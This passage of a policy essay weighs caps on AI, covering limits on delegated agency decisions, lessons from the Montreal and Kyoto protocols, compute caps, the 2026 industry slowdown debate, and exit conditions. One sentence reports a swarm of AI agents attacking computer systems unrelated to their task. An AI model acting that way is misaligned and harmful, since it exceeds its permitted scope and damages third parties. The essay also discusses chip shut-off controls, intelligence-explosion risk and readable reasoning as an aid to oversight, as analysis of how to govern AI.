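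Staff might also consult a chatbot privately, especially if their managers judged them on speed. The agency could block chatbots on its own computers, but not on personal phones. Planted errors wouldn't reveal private use, because there would be no official recommendation to falsify. Inspectors would have to look for indirect signs, such as caseworkers who suddenly started writing several decisions an hour in identical language.

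In the EU, an agency that let AI decide most applications alone would need a legal basis under Article 22 of the GDPR. The law that set the cap could provide that basis, along with a right of appeal to a person, which might make the cap attractive to governments that want to automate more than they can now. But the law would then authorise AI to make decisions it had not been allowed to make before, so legislators should first decide whether AI should make them at all.

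The design would suit tax assessments, visa applications, routine insurance claims and perhaps consumer loans, where a regulator can see every case. It wouldn't work for share trading, because people couldn't handle a random 30% of orders that last milliseconds. It also wouldn't cover the decisions that most influence everyone else's, such as how a ministry writes the benefit rules. Officials make few such decisions, each one is different, and AI could draft them all without changing the share of applications that people decide.

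## Getting a cap agreed and keeping it in force

One parliament can cap the share of benefit applications that AI decides, because the people it wants to protect and the agency it wants to restrain are in the same country. A cap on the world's compute needs rival governments to agree, and each would gain by exceeding the limit while the others kept to it. Many of the same governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which overcame this problem, and the Kyoto Protocol, which mostly didn't.

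### Why governments joined the Montreal Protocol

In the mid-1980s, companies in the United States and the European Community made about three-quarters of the world's CFCs. The largest producer, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market, but CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. DuPont had disputed the science for years but began to support international limits in 1986. It was working on replacements that would sell for more than CFCs, and a worldwide limit would create customers for them.

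The US government expected the country to gain far more from the treaty than it would spend. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports official estimates from the time that put the treaty's benefits to the United States at $3,575 billion, mostly from skin cancer deaths avoided, and its costs at $21 billion. If no other country had joined, American cuts alone would have brought benefits of $1,373 billion, about 65 times their cost. These figures cover many decades and depend on the value that officials gave a life, but only a very large error would change the conclusion.

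Poorer countries had less reason to join. China and India used few CFCs but expected to sell refrigerators to hundreds of millions of households. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years, and in 1990 its members set up a fund to pay those countries' costs of switching away from CFCs. The fund started with $160 million for three years and would get another $80 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Staying out had also become expensive. Members had to stop buying CFCs and products containing them, such as refrigerators, from countries outside the treaty. They then had to stop selling CFCs to those countries.

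### Treaties that enforce themselves

There is no world government to force a country to stay in a treaty. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett therefore asked when staying in would be each country's own best choice.

A simple version of the argument has 100 identical countries. Cutting pollution costs a country £5 billion, and each country's cut is worth £1.5 billion to every country, including itself. If all 100 cut, each gains 100 × 1.5 − 5 = £145 billion. But no country would cut alone, because it would pay £5 billion to get £1.5 billion. Three countries wouldn't do it together either, since each would get only £4.5 billion. Four would, because each would come out £1 billion ahead. If one left, the other three would stop cutting, and the country that left would lose its £1 billion gain.

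A fifth country has no reason to join. From outside, it gets 4 × 1.5 = £6 billion for nothing. Inside, it would get 5 × 1.5 − 5 = £2.5 billion. The treaty stays at four members out of a possible 100:

members of a stable treaty = cost of cutting ÷ own benefit, rounded up = 5 ÷ 1.5, rounded up = 4

Trade restrictions can change this. Suppose members refuse to trade with outsiders, and two countries that stop trading lose £0.1 billion each. If the treaty has k members, a country that joins regains its trade with them but loses its trade with the other 99 − k:

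joining pays if 0.1 × k − 0.1 × (99 − k) > 5 − 1.5

Countries outside the treaty prefer to stay out until it has 68 members, after which all of them want to join. The Montreal Protocol had a clause that suits this kind of tipping point. The protocol took effect only when at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it, so no government had to act before enough others were committed.

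Kyoto had no trade restrictions, and the United States expected to lose from it. Sunstein cites an estimate that it would cost the country $325 billion and bring $12 billion in benefits. Later research puts the damage from each tonne of CO₂ much higher, but American politicians judged the deal on the figures they had. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the US economy, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%, but it could refuse a target for that period or leave the treaty. Canada's emissions were far above its target when it announced its withdrawal in 2011. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett had criticised Kyoto for giving countries too little reason to join or comply.

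### How AI compares

| Condition | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol | Cap on AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | A small number of chemical companies | No, almost everyone burns fossil fuel | A few chip factories and leading developers |
| Substitutes | Available within years | Partial and expensive at the time | None without the same risks |
| Penalty for staying out | Trade restrictions | None | Possible, through the supply of chips |
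| Help for poorer countries | A fund, from 1990 | Some money through project credits | None agreed |
| Largest economy gains even if it acts alone | Yes, by a wide margin | No | Depends on the harm |

The small number of chip producers is the feature of AI that most favors a cap. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's proposed treaty, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories make the processors at the core of the world's AI chips. That is fewer than the number of plants that made CFCs.

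The biggest difference from the CFC phase-out is the lack of a substitute. DuPont could sell a different coolant, but a company that has to stop adding chips has nothing else that does the same work. The nearest equivalent is a better algorithm, which brings back the harm along with the benefit.

A group that included the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could refuse to sell chips and machines to any country outside the cap. That would hurt most countries badly. China would lose less, because it already can't buy the best American chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the most advanced that China could buy. Chinese companies had ordered few of them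 while they tried to build their own. Because the United States already withholds its best chips from China, it can't use that as a new threat, but it could offer to lift the restriction as part of a deal.

Whether a country gains by acting alone depends on which harm it wants to prevent. Scher argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its makers along with everyone else, so a government that believed this would have reason to hold back regardless of what others did. Limits on delegated decisions also bring much of their benefit at home, since a country that keeps human staff in its welfare offices protects its own citizens' influence. Slowing AI development is much more like cutting emissions under the Kyoto Protocol, because a country that slows down gives everyone a little more time to adapt but bears most of the burden itself, including the loss of its lead. This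 is a problem for supporters of a compute cap, because such a cap is better suited to limiting speed than to preventing the other harms.

### The size of the industry

Scher puts the CFC market at about $10 billion a year around 1987, compares it with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion, and calls AI roughly one and a half orders of magnitude (about 30 times) larger. The two dollar figures differ 400-fold, and they measure different things. Customers paid the $10 billion in one year, while investors valued the whole company at $4 trillion, including its profits for decades to come.

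Comparing sales with sales gives a much smaller gap. Nvidia's sales were $130.5 billion in its financial year to January 2025, 13 times the CFC figure, and more than $200 billion the following year. Prices have nearly tripled since 1987, so the $10 billion would be about $28 billion today, which reduces the ratio for those two years to between five and eight. But the $10 billion may be too high. DuPont had a quarter of the market and sold only about $600 million a year, which implies a world market of $2.4 billion, or nearly $7 billion in today's money. On that basis, Nvidia's sales are about 20 to 30 times as large, so Scher's overall estimate may be about right even though it rests on a faulty comparison.

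Whether a company opposes a cap probably depends more on how much it relies on the product than on the size of the market. DuPont could give up CFCs and lose only 2% of its revenue. Data-centre products made up 88% of Nvidia's sales in the year to January 2025, so Nvidia has a strong reason to oppose a cap on them.

### The slowdown debate of 2026

AI developers are in a different position from chipmakers, and in 2026 many of their staff asked for a way to slow down. On 28 July, Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter now has 1,171 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance too fast for people to understand or control. They wrote that each company and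 country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole field, in case that became necessary. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown or propose a numerical limit.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the letter, and on 12 September he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His two reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time well.

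The plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing doesn't mean halting. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed that a slower pace was needed.

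Within a week, chatbot subscribers had sued, alleging that the executives' public statements amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Courts have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements, since competitors who agree to produce less can usually charge more. Amodei even lists as a benefit of coordinated pacing that developers would not have to sacrifice "commercial advantage". A cap imposed by a legislature would largely avoid this legal problem, because the companies would not be making the agreement themselves.

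The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, were less enthusiastic. Shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but narrower cooperation possible, and the outcome roughly matched that forecast. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Donald Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI, and named the Department of Justice as the main safeguard. Xi called for AI to stay "under human control". *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump was reluctant to impose new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

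The United States and China agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese State Council used "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). A binding cap would require much closer agreement on definitions. China later described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

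In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides expected to share methods for testing models before release. The talks included no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

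Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should not take major military action by itself and that a human must always be involved. This in effect caps AI's share of one class of decisions at zero, though the two governments would still have to define "major" and "involved". AsiaOne reports that in the same week the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Trump and Xi expect to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

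The domestic debate had meanwhile become more specific. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation but called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". One principle is a speed limit that would require a company that had finished a much more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if it continued throughout. These are medians from a model with wide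 uncertainty, but they suggest that workers would gain a few months at most. Lifland prefers limits on research compute, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States sought a deal with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that federal rules should let states go further, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

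*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, describes a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Of the main federal proposals, it comes closest to limiting the speed of the field. But regulators would have to measure capabilities, which is difficult, and most of the draft's provisions would start only after 18 months. At the pace Amodei describes, the models could be very different by then. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but a bill would normally still need Trump's signature.

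Bans on new data centres would limit total compute more directly. Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a national moratorium, partly to give democracy time to catch up with AI. Bans have local support that a limit on FLOP would not, from people who dislike the noise or blame data centres for their electricity bills. But compute could still grow under a ban, because owners could put newer chips in existing buildings and companies could build elsewhere.

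Public opinion seems to favour some kind of restraint. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the polling partnership AP-NORC found that 64% of American adults held that view. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still object to a limit that makes their chatbot slower or more expensive, so the poll is weak evidence of support for a cap. There is also very little polling outside a few rich countries.

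### If the agreement collapses

An agreement that later breaks down could leave the world worse off than no agreement. Tom Davidson of Forethought makes this objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which governments hold back software from about 2030 while companies keep adding chips. He warns that those chips would feed an intelligence explosion if the controls failed. The project estimates that ten times as much compute makes such an explosion about five times as fast. Total compute in the scenario grows 100-fold by 2033, which would make the explosion 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast, and another 100-fold by 2040, which would make it about 600 times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

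Unused algorithms would add to the danger. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms if they publish them, but an international consortium can forbid the use of those algorithms. A government that decided to cheat could start using all the forbidden algorithms at once. More countries and companies would also own enough chips to cheat, and each might break the agreement first for fear that another would.

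Plan A relies on a deterrent. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within reach of a Chinese attack, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips also stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted permission from the other side. Davidson doubts that this would work quickly enough. If China took several days to detect an American violation, the intelligence explosion might already be over, or the Americans might have copied their models to a safe place. They could also have secretly disabled the shut-off and sent troops to defend the sites.

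Davidson worries most that China would choose not to strike if the United States cheated. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects an attack to bring retaliation. Under Plan A, the same expectation would protect the United States, since China would lose its own data centres if it destroyed America's. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the United States could quickly rebuild. Punishing the violation would destroy most of both countries' physical economies, and some of their leaders might not consider the violation dangerous.

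The deterrent is the scenario's answer to this problem, which Davidson raised with its writers before publication. Another reply is that extra compute can make AI safer, because developers can run large models that reason in readable text, while small models might need to reason in a form people can't follow. Davidson accepts that this is a major advantage. The objection also matters less to people who are very pessimistic. If an ordinary intelligence explosion were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. The objection matters far more to someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a shortage of chips might prevent an explosion.

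One of Davidson's possible fixes is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but Trump and Xi agreed in November that AI should not do this.

Davidson leans towards the opposite plan, in which governments ban new chips and chip factories and let software improve slowly. If that went badly, they could still add chips later, whereas a government that had spent ten years building data centres would be very reluctant to destroy them. The plan's main drawback is that it gives up the safety advantage of extra compute. Algorithms also leak to secret projects much more easily than chips do.

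This reasoning favours a tight cap on total compute over a ceiling on individual training runs. If a cap on the stock of chips collapsed, companies would have to build more chips before they could use much more compute, although they would have better algorithms immediately. If a ceiling on training runs collapsed, companies might already have the chips.

### When to lift the limit

Before they sign, governments will also want to know how a cap would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none lists the goals that, once met, would end it. They mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave early. No country has used the Montreal Protocol's withdrawal clause, but the United States has used the Paris Agreement's twice and left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

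The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a useful precedent because it capped each major navy's total battleship tonnage. The cap lasted among military rivals until the end of 1936, though some members violated it. It ended because Japan had given the required two years' notice in December 1934.

Finke considers a limit on training compute signed by the NATO countries and China, and grades different conditions for relaxing it. "Accuracy" here means how well the condition shows that the risk has really fallen:

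| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Freedom left to each country | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and society's preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

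Ending the cap on a fixed date is simple, but companies that expected it to end could spend the last year preparing for a race. If the cap ended after a period without incidents, the lack of incidents might only mean that the cap was working, and someone who wanted to keep it could cause an incident on purpose. Progress in preparedness is the most accurate condition for ending the cap, but experts don't agree on how much would be enough.

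Finke proposes imposing the limit now and writing the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the members couldn't agree, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. Any member could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

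The weak point is that the limit expires unless members agree to extend it, so a government that wanted it to end could refuse every proposed condition and wait. A safer rule would keep the limit in force until members voted to change it, though fewer governments would sign that. Five years is also a long time to leave the limit unchanged. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same amount of compute would do 243 times as much by the end. Finke recognises that a compute limit would not stop progress, but the organisation would need the power to tighten the limit as well as relax it.

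Exit conditions are easier to write for some diffuse harms than for superintelligence. A government that capped compute to slow job losses could promise to raise the cap once displaced workers had reliable income support. It would not have to settle any scientific dispute about AI, and both workers and companies would have reason to want the support in place quickly.

### Resilience and reform instead of a cap

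If income support makes a higher limit acceptable, a government could provide that support now and skip the cap. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for something close to this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to transform society and keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They want governments to reform institutions, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

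If the speed at which institutions can change limits AI's spread more than compute does, a compute cap restricts the wrong thing. A hospital that needs five years to rewrite its procedures and retrain its staff will take about that long whether the world's compute doubles or quadruples. A cap could also make society more fragile. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warns that attempts to restrict who can have powerful AI would concentrate it in a few companies and create single points of failure.

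Resilience also avoids the problem that made the Kyoto Protocol fail. A country that pays displaced workers, keeps trained staff in its benefit offices or secures its power grid gets most of the benefit itself, even if China and the United States do nothing. These measures also don't require counting the world's chips or inspecting foreign data centres.

Supporters of a cap can answer that it would give institutions time to reform. Amodei argues for pacing partly because he thinks society needs longer to decide how to use AI. The disagreement is largely about whether institutions can speed up enough without slowing the technology. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. No legislature has sped up that much in that time. Still, faster progress in the laboratory doesn't necessarily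 mean faster change in hospitals and ministries. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

Resilience suits job losses and cyberattacks, where governments can prepare for damage and repair much of it. It is less convincing against the gradual loss of human influence, because the institutions that would have to reform themselves are the ones handing their decisions to AI. A ministry under pressure to cut costs may automate its case work long before anyone redesigns the ministry to keep people in charge. A legal limit on what the ministry may delegate could be part of the reform, and it would not need foreign governments' consent.
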